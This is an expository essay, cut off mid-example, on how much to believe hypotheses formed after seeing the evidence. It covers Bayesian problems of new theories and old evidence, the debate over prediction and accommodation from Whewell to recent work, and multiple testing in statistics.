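# Hypotheses invented after the evidence: how much to believe them

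## Why a late hypothesis is a problem for rational belief

A late hypothesis is one that somebody first thinks of after learning the evidence that bears on it. Doctors, detectives and scientists often come up with one to explain an unexpected result. How much to believe such a hypothesis is a question for both statistics and epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief. The question is hard largely because Bayesianism, the most fully developed theory of rational belief, has an exact rule for revising opinions about hypotheses already under consideration but none for a hypothesis introduced afterwards. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this difficulty a standing topic in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), though scientists had argued over related matters since the nineteenth century.

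An example from the philosophical literature illustrates most of the puzzle. A food inspector visits a restaurant anonymously to find out whether its kitchen takes the legally required precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and tests each with a strip that turns positive if the dish carries a dangerous strain of Salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes, that a careless one infects 20%, and that the strips are always accurate. All five strips turn positive. It occurs to her only then that the strips may have been contaminated before she arrived, in which case they would turn positive whatever she tested.

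Most people would say that her hypothesis is plausible, and that the five positives are her reason for thinking so. Standard Bayesianism does not easily yield either judgment.

### The inspector's reasoning with two hypotheses

Bayesians describe opinions by credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. Betting gives a rough way to measure them: someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow should think $50 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains. Betting also gives a reason to obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* imagines a person with a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation. That person will pay $75 for a bet on the claim and $30 for a bet against it, then collect $100 whatever happens, for a sure loss of $5. To avoid such losses, credences in hypotheses that exclude each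 other and cover every case have to add up to 1. This requirement causes much of the trouble with late hypotheses.

Before the food arrives, the inspector has two hypotheses, "clean" and "careless", and no reason to favour either, so she gives each a credence of 0.5. These are her priors, her credences before she takes the evidence into account.

Next she needs the likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence, here five positives out of five, or E for short. If the dishes are independent of one another, the likelihoods are

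clean: 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001 (1 in 10 billion)

careless: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 (1 in 3,125)

The rule for learning from E is conditionalization: the new credence in a hypothesis should equal the old credence in it given E. In practice she drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again add up to 1. Bayes' theorem does the arithmetic. Her new credence in "clean", its posterior, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product for every hypothesis on her list:

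P(clean given E) = (0.5 × 0.01⁵) / (0.5 × 0.01⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.0000003

That is about 3 in 10 million. "Careless" gets all the rest, a credence of roughly 0.9999997.

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence than without it. Eells gives this as the standard definition in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*. By that definition, the five positives confirm "careless" very strongly. The result depends little on the even priors. If she had been 99% sure beforehand that the kitchen was clean, the five positives would still have lowered her credence in "clean" to about 3 in 100,000.

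Yet her near-certainty is odd, because even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes out of five only once in 3,125 such visits. She is nearly certain of a hypothesis that made the evidence very improbable, only because its one rival made the evidence even less probable. If her second hypothesis had been a slightly careless kitchen that infects 2% of its dishes, the chance of five infected dishes would have been about three in a billion, and she would still have ended with a credence of 0.97 in that hypothesis. Dividing by the sum over the list makes her credences add up to 1, so whatever credence the other hypotheses lose goes to the best one listed, however bad it is.

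So 0.9999997 is the credence she should have in "careless" if one of her two hypotheses is true. If neither is true, more testing will not reveal it. A sixth positive strip would multiply the odds for "careless" over "clean" by another twenty, to 64 million to one, and if the strips are dirty, each further dish she tests can make her more confident. European police had a similar problem. Between 1993 and 2009 they recovered the same unknown woman's DNA from 40 crime scenes in Austria, France and Germany, including six murders, and inferred that she was a serial killer. In March 2009 investigators concluded that the DNA belonged to a worker at the factory that made the cotton swabs used to collect the samples.

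### A hypothesis that was on no list

Now the thought about the strips arrives. What should the inspector's credence in it be?

She can't get the answer from conditionalization, because it turns old credences into new ones and she has no old credence in dirty strips. Representing her earlier state by a credence of 0 would be worse. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the credence would stay at 0 whatever the evidence. The problem of new theories is that standard Bayesian reasoning has no rule for giving credence to a hypothesis that was not on the agent's list. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces this problem to the requirement that credences sum to 1. The credences in the existing hypotheses already do, so nothing is left for a new one.

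Strevens points out that someone whose credences in the known theories sum to 1 should accept terrible odds on a bet that no plausible new theory will turn up. Before she thought of the new hypothesis, the inspector should have been willing to risk $100 to win a cent on a bet that the truth was either "clean" or "careless" as she understood them. Hardly any inspector would take that bet, which suggests that credences summing to 1 over a short list never described her full state of mind.

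A defender of conditionalization can answer that the rule was meant to govern only changes of credence, not the forming of a first opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that it does not cover the whole case. When the inspector takes dirty strips seriously, her credence in "careless" has to come down from 0.9999997. This changes a credence she already had, and she has changed it just by thinking, without ordering another dish or reading another strip.

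The same problem arises outside laboratories. Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories* describes someone who finds pears in the fridge and becomes more confident, from about 0.5 to about 0.8, that a roommate has been shopping. Conditionalization easily handles that step. Then the person notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and considers for the first time that Nina, a friend who grows pears, might have dropped by. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. Many have concluded from such cases that orthodox Bayesianism must be abandoned, though *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends it against this argument.

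### Evidence that is already certain

Suppose the inspector gets past this obstacle and settles on a credence in the dirty-strips hypothesis. She would now like to count the five positives in its favour, since they fit it perfectly. But she has already seen them, so her credence in this evidence, E, is 1, and a short proof shows that E cannot raise her credence in the hypothesis. Let H be any hypothesis.

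If P(E) = 1, then P(H and not-E) = 0, so P(H and E) = P(H).

Therefore P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The probability of H given E is the same as it was without E, so by the definition of confirmation, E does not confirm H, and conditionalizing on E a second time changes nothing. This is the problem of old evidence. Glymour's own version of the proof uses Bayes' theorem and shows why the evidence lost its force. Once E is certain, its probability given any hypothesis that has not been ruled out is also 1. At the start of the meal, the probability of the five positives given a clean kitchen was 1 in 10 billion. By the end, the inspector's credence in the five positives given a clean kitchen is 1, because she saw them happen. Her current credences no longer reflect the differences between likelihoods that made the evidence so strong.

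Allowing for slight doubt about the observation does little to solve the problem. If her credence in E is 0.99 and H entails E, then P(H given E) is P(H) divided by 0.99, which raises a hypothesis from 0.10 to only about 0.101. Glymour makes the general point that when evidence is nearly certain, the posterior stays very close to the prior.

He also considers the reply that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". A perfect reasoner would have listed every possible hypothesis from the beginning, including dirty strips, and updated them all as the strips turned. Strevens agrees that the theory assumes this, and thinks it a little unfair to say that Bayesianism gets old evidence wrong when its idealization was meant to keep the question from arising. Glymour thinks the reply misses the point, because Bayesians try to explain how good scientists reason by treating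 them as approximately ideal Bayesians, and good scientists constantly argue from old evidence. Copernicus relied on observations astronomers had made over millennia, Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws Kepler had already established, and Einstein's main argument for general relativity in 1915 rested on an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had been known for half a century. If the theory of the ideal reasoner counts all these arguments as mistakes, it is a poor approximation of how good scientists reason when they argue from old evidence.

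Aronowitz calls the two problems twins, and people easily confuse them, but each can occur without the other. If the inspector thinks of the dirty-strips hypothesis in the taxi, before she has tested anything, she faces only the problem of new theories. No rule gives her a credence for the hypothesis, but once she has picked one, she can conditionalize on the test results as they come in. She faces only the problem of old evidence if she asks the next morning whether the five positives support "careless", which was on her list all along. Her credence in the positives is now 1, so by the proof they do not support it.

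That second problem is milder, and Eells has a plausible solution to it. On his account, confirmation can be an event. When the strips turned, the positives raised her credence in "careless", and they remain part of her evidence for it because that event took place. They can't raise it again, but they don't need to. This solution doesn't work for the dirty-strips hypothesis, because she had no credence in it for the positives to raise when the strips turned. A late hypothesis faces both problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other.

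### What the inspector still has to decide

The inspector could naturally go back and give the new hypothesis the prior she would have given it had she thought of it at the restaurant door. But she can't use the likelihood to choose that prior. Contaminated strips always turn positive, so they give the five positives a probability of 1, and on equal priors dirty strips would be more than three thousand times as probable as a careless kitchen. Yet anyone can invent a hypothesis with a likelihood of 1 once the result is known, whatever the result. For example, a vengeful waiter who infected exactly the dishes she ordered would also have made five positives certain. If late hypotheses received priors as generous as those of the original hypotheses, the latest invention would nearly always end up the most probable. If they received none, nobody could ever find out that the strips were dirty.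 The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, which the inspector has to choose knowing what conclusion it will lead to.

She must also decide whether she may count the five positives as evidence for the hypothesis, since she thought it up to explain them. Eells holds that evidence does not confirm a theory designed to account for it. The theory may still draw support from its simplicity, its likeness to other successful theories, or the fact that its truth would explain the evidence. Strevens thinks this sort of view conflicts with scientific practice, because Darwin built his theory to account for the origin of species and got considerable credit for doing so. The inspector's case seems to favour Strevens, since without the five positives she would have no particular reason to suspect the strips. Eells also allows the hypothesis some support from the fact that dirty strips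 would explain the positives, so it is not obvious how much difference it makes to deny that the positives themselves support it.

How the idea came to her may also matter. She might have remembered a manufacturer's recall notice, run through forty explanations to find one that fitted, or heard it from the owner of the restaurant. The hypothesis and its likelihood are the same in each case, but few people would trust it equally in all three. Aronowitz argues that how to treat a new theory should depend in part on where it came from, since people work some theories out in careful stages and arrive at others on a whim or by chance. Bayes' theorem has no term for the origin of a hypothesis. If the owner's suggestion deserves less trust than the recall notice, the difference has to enter through the prior or as further evidence with its own likelihood.

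## Does it matter whether the theory or the data came first? The debate since the 1840s

If the inspector had written "are these strips clean?" in her notebook before the meal, most people would take her suspicion more seriously than if it had occurred to her while she was looking at five positive strips. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether they should. They call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation", and contrast it with predicting facts that nobody used to build the theory. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when somebody fitted the theory to it.

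Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. One predicts a result and then obtains it. Another obtains the result and then alters her theory to fit. A third obtains the result in secret, alters her theory, and publicly "predicts" what she already knows. Most people would call the third scientist a cheat, but what she has misrepresented depends on whether accommodation, or fitting a theory to a known result, supports the theory as well as prediction does. If it does, she has lied only about the order in which she worked; otherwise she has also claimed more evidence than she has.

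### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The debate grew out of an older dispute about explaining observations by postulating things that can't be observed. Critics of this "method of hypothesis" complained that its users could always adjust a hypothesis to fit the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the scientists John Herschel and William Whewell answered that some of these hypotheses also predicted phenomena nobody had yet observed. Whewell argued that luck could not explain the success of a theory whose surprising predictions came true, so the theory had to be true.

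That goes too far, since a false theory can make good predictions for reasons other than chance. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy is a standard example. But John Stuart Mill rejected even the modest version of Whewell's claim. In 1843 he wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them any weight.

Mill's denial left the intuition unexplained. The economist John Maynard Keynes explained it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He noted that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for proposing it. If the data then agree, both that reason and the fit support the hypothesis, whereas a hypothesis proposed only because it fits has no support beyond the fit. If a hypothesis was only a guess,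 proposing it in advance adds nothing. In Bayesian terms, Keynes attributes the whole difference to the prior.

The philosopher Colin Howson later supported Keynes with a short argument about priors. Suppose that two rival frameworks each have a prior of 0.1. The rigid framework entails a certain result. The adjustable one contains a constant that could take any of ten equally likely values, only one of which yields the result. Once the result is in, supporters of the adjustable framework set the constant to that value, so their version also entails the result. But this version had a prior of only 0.01, because the framework's 0.1 was spread over ten versions. Since the likelihoods are equal, the rigid framework ends up ten times as probable as the fitted version. This gives prediction an advantage over accommodation that doesn't depend on whether the theory or the data came first.

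This partly answers the worry that anyone can invent a hypothesis with a likelihood of 1 once the result is known. If the inventor could have adjusted the hypothesis to fit any result, its prior probability has to be divided among all the possible adjustments. The inspector still has to decide how large that prior probability was before it was divided.

### From new facts to unused facts

In the twentieth century Karl Popper made prediction central to the philosophy of science. He was struck by how easily followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event after it had happened, whereas Einstein's theory made definite predictions that could have proved wrong. Popper is a predictivist only in a loose sense, because he denied that any evidence, predicted or not, could make a theory probable. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes, each with a core of fixed assumptions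 and a belt of adjustable ones. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicted some new fact.

Both men counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory was built. On that criterion, the support for a theory can depend on whether a distant laboratory finished its work shortly before or shortly after the theory was built. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that support depends instead on the role the fact played in building the theory, and John Worrall developed the idea. Philosophers came to call a fact "use-novel" for a theory if the theory wasn't built to fit it, however long the fact had been known. Zahar's example was the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he thought Einstein had known about but not used.

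Most later writers have adopted this criterion. Dellsén gives the main reason in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*: any advantage of prediction is equally present when the data are old but played no part in the theory's design. But finding out what a theorist used is much harder than looking up a date, and a theorist who knew a result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing. Jarrett Leplin and several other philosophers also found it odd that a theory's standing should depend on its author's hopes and intentions.

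The change of criterion matters a great deal for hypotheses invented after the evidence. If only facts discovered after a hypothesis was proposed can support it, the earlier evidence never counts. Under use-novelty, old facts can count if the theorist did not use them to form the hypothesis. The inspector's five positives still don't count under this rule, because they prompted the idea of dirty strips.

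### Support from facts the theory was built to fit

Some philosophers have held that the facts used to build a hypothesis give it no support. Ronald Giere argued for this in 1984 on the grounds that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The theorist was certain to arrive at some hypothesis that fitted the outcome, but the particular hypothesis has a fixed content, and the experiment could have had an outcome that contradicted it.

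Howson also gave a simple counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, then infers that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. If 620 of 1,000 draws were black, the hypothesis might be that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. This hypothesis came directly from the data, yet the same data support it very well by ordinary statistical standards.

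Dellsén points out another awkward consequence of Giere's view. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of results, and its author then modifies it to fit one more. The new version was designed to fit all the results, including the old ones, so by Giere's standard it has no support. The old version would still count as strongly supported, even though it fits the facts less well.

The view that accommodated facts never support a theory is therefore false. But the urn is an easier case than the restaurant. Every possible proportion of black tickets was on the list before the first draw, and everybody already trusted the model of independent draws with a constant chance. A Bayesian could have spread a prior over the proportions and conditionalized as usual. The person with the urn chose a hypothesis late, but from a list that already existed, whereas the inspector's list had not included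 dirty strips.

Worrall's account explains why the urn data count for so much and why other accommodated facts count for so little. In *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (2001), he and the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri distinguish facts that were merely known when a theory appeared from facts that scientists needed to settle some detail the theory left open. Only the second kind carry less weight as evidence for the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists work it out from the pattern of bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes are conclusive evidence for that wavelength if one already accepts the wave theory, but they are no reason to accept the theory in the first place.

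Scerri and Worrall compare this with a creationist who holds that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-shaped patterns already in the rocks. The fossils give people who are already creationists an excellent reason to adopt this version, but they give nobody else a reason to become a creationist. By contrast, the fact that planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards fully supported Copernicus's theory, even though astronomers had known it for centuries. It follows directly from the idea that we are watching from a moving planet that overtakes some planets and is overtaken by others. Ptolemy's followers had to work out the relevant speeds from the observations.

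According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Worrall's mature test asks whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, regardless of how they actually used it. The inspector could have thought of contaminated strips in the taxi, and that hypothesis has no part she could have adjusted to fit three positives and two negatives. But if she supposes that a vengeful waiter infected some of the dishes, she has to use the strips to work out which ones he chose. By Worrall's test, the positives support contamination outright, but they support the detailed story about the waiter only for someone who already believes he infected some of the dishes. Worrall doesn't supply a prior for contamination, so the inspector can use his test to sort late hypotheses but not to decide how much to believe any of them.

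### Ninety-nine coin flips

Worrall's account gives timing as such no role. Maher (1988) makes the best-known argument that timing does matter, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. In his example, someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times and gets an apparently random sequence. A subject who watched is asked for the first 100 results, lists the 99 they saw, and predicts that the next will be heads. In a second version, the subject predicts all 100 results before any toss. The first 99 predictions turn out to be right, and the hundredth is again heads.

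Both subjects propose the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet the people Maher asked gave heads a probability of about 1/2 in the first version and close to 1 in the second. They reasoned that the caller must have some way of predicting the coin.

Maher shows that a Bayesian can agree. Let R be the proposition that the subject's method is completely reliable, and suppose for simplicity that the only alternative is random guessing. A reliable method was bound to get all 99 calls right. A guesser had a chance of (1/2)⁹⁹, about 1.6 in a million trillion trillion. After the 99 successes, R is therefore far more probable than luck as long as

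P(R) ≫ (1/2)⁹⁹ (1 − P(R)).

Almost any prior satisfies this. Someone who began with a credence of one in a trillion that anybody can foresee coin tosses should now put the odds that this subject can at about 600,000 trillion to one. Forty correct calls would have been enough to make the odds roughly even. For the subject who read back the list, P(R) stays at one in a trillion, because anyone can read back a list.

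The credence in heads on the hundredth toss follows from the credence in R. A reliable method will be right, and a guesser will be right half the time, so with P(R) now standing for the updated credence,

P(heads) = P(R) + 1/2 × (1 − P(R)).

For the caller this is very nearly 1, and for the reciter it is very nearly 1/2.

Opponents of predictivism had argued that the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence. Maher agrees, but points out that the evidence includes how the person arrived at the hypothesis.

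Maher says the result depends on assumptions. If we are certain that a method is reliable, or that it is random, prediction adds nothing. Prediction can even count against a hypothesis. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin 100 times in private and show people the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads. Being shown the results is then itself a sign that the hundredth toss was heads.

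In 2001, Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both subjects say that the alternation will continue. The reciter now seems about as believable as the caller. Lange concluded that the original contrast wasn't due to prediction as such. An irregular list of tosses looks like what philosophers call an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims so unrelated that establishing one gives us no evidence about the others. He thought the caller's success persuades us that the tosses are connected after all, which isn't needed when they alternate because we can see the pattern for ourselves.

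The example damages Maher's argument less than it seems to. The 1/2 in his formula is the chance that a guesser is right about the next toss. After 99 strict alternations, most of us would expect the next toss to continue the pattern, whoever was guessing, so this chance rises to, say, 0.99. The reciter's forecast then has a probability of 0.99 and the caller's nearly 1, so the caller keeps an advantage of at most 0.01. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Lange's suggestion fails and that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts.

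### Fudging and aiming

Scientists rarely just recite their data, so Maher's reciter may seem an unfair stand-in for someone who accommodates. Peter Lipton's explanation of predictivism is closer to ordinary research. Scientists who must make a theory fit an awkward fact are tempted to fudge the theory, which they can't do to fit a result they don't have yet. For example, chemists once held that burning substances give off a substance called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

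An obvious objection to Lipton's argument is that we can inspect the theory itself. Negative weight is a bad idea whenever someone proposes it, and a chemist who can see that learns nothing more from the date. Scerri and Worrall make this objection, arguing that suspicion has no place in an objective account of evidence and that experts could determine whether a theory was fudged. Lipton answered that scientists judge such things imperfectly, especially in their own work. That seems right, and it makes his argument strongest for the people least able to inspect the theory. It also gives those who can inspect it some reason to distrust their own sense that dirty strips are a natural explanation.

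Roger White (2003) compared the theorist to an archer and asked why she picked a theory that entails the data. She may have designed it to, or she may have been aiming well, meaning that her way of choosing theories gave her a good chance of reaching the truth. We learn nothing about her aim from the fit if we know she designed the theory to produce it. If she didn't, the fit is evidence that she aims well, and so that the rest of her theory is right too.

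White's argument does not account for the number of archers. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that in a long competition among many theorists, a successful prediction is a poor guide to truth. If a thousand theorists each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the target by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and that is the one we hear about. Few scientific predictions are nearly as improbable as 99 correct coin calls, which no crowd of guessers could explain, so a reader who hears only about the successes should estimate how many predictions failed and trust the successes less accordingly.

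### The same story told before and after a DNA test

In a courtroom, the person proposing a hypothesis may have a strong motive to make it fit the evidence. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, worked through a murder case closely modelled on a real one in California in which Thompson had advised the defence. Someone has stabbed a drug dealer to death in a park at night. The prosecution says the defendant did it, while the defence says the defendant had come to buy drugs and saw a third man do it.

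The two researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram of hypotheses and evidence in which each item's probability depends on the items leading to it. They started from even odds and chose the probabilities by their own judgment.

| Evidence | Probability if he is the killer | Probability if he is a witness | Probability of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% |
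| The victim's blood was on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| A local resident saw nobody else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| He refused to answer police questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 97% |

The defendant then describes the killer as "a huge Samoan guy", in a city where about 1% of people are Pacific Islanders. A consultant also reports that DNA from an unknown person at the scene is about 300 times more probable if that person is Samoan than if they belong to another group.

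The probability of guilt falls to 36% if the defendant had not heard about the DNA result when he told his story, and is over 90% if he had. It is 84% when the network leaves open whether he knew. Without the DNA result, his story would have raised it to 99%, because a Samoan killer was so unlikely to begin with.

The reason is that a guilty man was more likely to tell this particular story if he knew about the DNA. Mortera and Thompson put the probability at 5% if he didn't know and 100% if he did. In a rough calculation, the odds of guilt before the last two items are about 38 to 1. For an uninformed defendant, guilt gets a weight of 38 × 0.05, or 1.9. A Samoan killer gets 0.01 × 300, or 3, since an honest witness would certainly have reported one. That makes guilt a little under 40% probable, close to the network's figure. For an informed defendant, guilt keeps its full weight of 38. Innocence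 gets about 3.5, which includes some chance that he saw a different killer and lied about it. Guilt is then again more than 90% probable.

The 36% is only a rough estimate. Mortera and Thompson considered 1% for the chance that an uninformed guilty man would pick a Samoan, but chose 5% because of stereotypes about big Samoan men. With 1%, the same rough calculation gives a probability of guilt of about 11%. The direction of the effect is still hard to dispute, and the effect comes entirely from ordinary likelihoods.

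It also doesn't favour new evidence over old. When the defendant speaks first, his story is the old evidence and the DNA result is new. When the consultant reports first, the DNA result is old and the story is new. For the running, the blood and the silence, the order makes no difference. Mortera and Thompson conclude that order matters when it lets someone shape the theory to the evidence or the evidence to the theory.

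### When accommodation is safer

Dellsén argues that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to existing data, has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, by fraud or self-deception, while a scientist who has no hypothesis yet does not. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered "N-rays" by watching sparks grow slightly brighter, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, which did not exist.

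Dellsén's formal argument uses Jeffrey conditionalization, which extends the usual rule for updating credences to data one is not quite certain of. The new credence in a hypothesis is an average of the credence it would have if the data were accurate and the credence it would have if they were not, weighted by the probability of each case. Suppose the hypothesis deserves a credence of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they aren't. Someone who is 99% sure of accommodated data should then have a credence of 0.794, and someone who is 95% sure of predicted data should have 0.77. The gap is small unless there is real reason to suspect the data, and Dellsén allows that prediction may have other advantages that outweigh it.

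Syrjänen accepts that accommodation has well-known dangers, such as fudging and overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, treat overfitting as the key to the whole dispute. But Syrjänen finds that prediction has comparable dangers, and that accommodating more data can often outweigh any advantage prediction does have. In a later article, which Mortera and Thompson quote, Syrjänen judges the two "roughly on a par", with accommodation perhaps even superior in present-day science. If so, coming after the data is only weak evidence against a hypothesis, and a reader would do better to ask how much data it fits and how freely its author could adjust it.

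### What chemists made of Mendeleev's table

Predictivists have often appealed to the behaviour of scientists, and their favourite case is the periodic table. By 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev had arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight, left gaps where elements seemed to be missing, and described three of the missing elements in detail. Chemists found the first, gallium, in the 1870s, then scandium, and germanium in 1886. Maher argues that the first two discoveries sharply raised confidence in the third prediction. Two more elements added very little to the data from the first 62, he says, so chemists must have been impressed that these two had been predicted. Lipton wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions", and took the Royal Society's award of its Davy Medal to Mendeleev in 1882 as a sign of this.

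Scerri and Worrall checked the records and found that the Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had published essentially the same table and predicted no new elements. In its citation, the Society praised the regularities among the known elements and did not mention any new ones. Mendeleev's record of predictions was also worse than the legend suggests. Four of the nine further predictions on one historian's list failed. In 1904 he was still predicting that the ether, the medium then supposed to carry light, was made of an element lighter than hydrogen, with an atomic weight of 0.17. As Scerri and Worrall acknowledge, many of these failures came to light too late to affect opinion in 1882, so they are better evidence of whether the confidence would have been justified than of whether chemists felt it.

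Stephen Brush made the most careful historical case for predictivism using the periodic table. He had looked for support for it in several other episodes, including the bending of starlight, without finding any, and he thought the periodic table was his first example. He went through chemistry journals and textbooks published between 1871 and 1890. Of the 197 articles that mentioned the periodic law, 65 also mentioned its confirmed predictions. So did 43 of the 76 textbooks that mentioned the law, and 20 of 25 American and British textbooks from the last five years of the period.

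Scerri and Worrall read these counts as evidence against predictivism, since many authors who accepted the law left out the supposed main reason for accepting it. But counting mentions is a crude way to measure how much the predictions mattered, because an author might include gallium because it makes a good story, or leave it out because it is rare. Brush ranked the predictions third among chemists' reasons, behind the table's account of the known elements and its corrections to accepted atomic weights. He still thought that one predicted element counted for more than one known element fitted into the table, "but not thirty-one times as much!"

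The best argument that the order doesn't matter comes from the discovery of gallium. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran had never heard of Mendeleev's prediction and found the element by his own methods. He might as easily have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published any table. Scerri and Worrall call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported the table much less. They also argue that fitting in argon, an unforeseen gas of a new kind, mattered as much to the table's success as any prediction. Pulkkinen, in *The Value of Completeness*, doubts that the case supports either side, because Mendeleev could make his predictions only by first accommodating the known elements. Chemists encountered the predictions and accommodations together, and we can't separate their effects from the surviving documents.

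### Timing in itself or timing as a sign

Philosophers now distinguish strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself, from weak predictivism, the view that prediction is a sign of something else that is good. Very few philosophers oppose weak predictivism. White called it uncontroversial, and even Robin Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, granted that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory. Weak predictivists disagree mainly about what prediction is a sign of. Maher thinks it is a sign of a reliable method, Lange of a coherent theory, and Lipton of the absence of fudging. Deborah Mayo thinks it is a sign of a severe test, one the theory would probably have failed if it were false. Douglas and Magnus think it can be a sign of different things in different cases.

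Philosophers still disagree about whether timing would matter to someone who knew everything else. Suppose an evaluator has the theory, all the data, the background knowledge, and a full account of which facts the theorist used to set which details of the theory. Worrall thinks that learning the order of events would give this evaluator no further reason to believe or doubt the theory. White thinks it would, because even a fully informed scientist cannot be certain how reliable her instruments and standards of judgment are, and successful predictions are evidence that they work. Douglas and Magnus object to the question because no scientist is ever that well informed.

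Worrall seems right about the ideal case as it is usually described, because White's evaluator still doesn't know how reliable the methods are. The timing in White's argument is therefore also a sign, in this case of a reliability that nobody can check directly. How much weight it deserves depends on who is judging. Eric Barnes (2008) points out that when a credible scientist backs a theory before the evidence is in, outsiders learn that she has reasons they may not know about, and her success then supports those reasons. Here Keynes's diagnosis supports prediction. An outsider who reads the inspector's report has to treat the lateness of her hypothesis as a clue to how she reached it. The inspector mostly knows how she reached it, and can ask directly whether she had independent grounds to suspect the strips, how freely she could have adjusted the idea, and how many others she tried first.

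## What goes wrong when a hypothesis is sought in the data: statistics since the 1950s

One question the inspector can ask herself is how many other ideas she tried first, and statisticians have worked on it for decades. Their usual tool is the significance test. A researcher takes a null hypothesis, normally the claim that some effect does not exist, and calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the researcher calls a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less "significant" and rejects the null hypothesis. Someone who follows this rule will, in the long run, reject about one in twenty of the true null hypotheses they test.

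A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't show what to believe instead. If the null hypothesis is that the kitchen is clean, five positives out of five is the most extreme result possible, so the p-value is the probability of getting five positives in a clean kitchen, 1 in 10 billion. It is the same whether the inspector then blames the cook or the strips.

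### Twenty tests at 5%

The one-in-twenty error rate assumes that the researcher settled on the test before seeing the results. Suppose instead that someone tests m null hypotheses, all of them true, and that the tests are independent. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

If independent tests each use a 5% significance threshold and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% for two tests, 64% for twenty and more than 99% for a hundred. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate.

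Leslie Kish gave a well-known example in 1959, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Researchers had compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and how well the children adjusted to school, and found a number of high correlations. Even ten features and ten traits would make 100 pairs, and about five would be significant at the 5% level even if upbringing had no effect. A researcher who picked out a significant pair and then thought of a reason for it would have very little evidence that the hypothesis was true, even though it fitted the data.

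The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, only p-values of 0.0025 or less then count as significant, and the chance of any false success falls back to just under 5%. But the researcher will also miss more real effects.

The correction also requires knowing the number of tests, which nobody knows in an open-ended search, as Rubin (2026) points out in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. An error rate describes what would happen over many samples, and a researcher who keeps trying analyses until one works may need two attempts with this sample but ten with another. Likewise, the inspector can count the explanations she considered, but not the ones she would have considered if the strips had come out differently.

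### What a search costs in Bayesian terms

Bayesians use the prior to account for a search. Suppose at most one of twenty possible links between upbringing and later traits is real. Someone has a credence of 0.5 that none of them is real and divides the other 0.5 equally among the twenty, giving each link 0.025. A test would give a significant result 80% of the time for a real link and 5% of the time for a spurious one. The researchers run all twenty tests, and only the thirteenth is significant.

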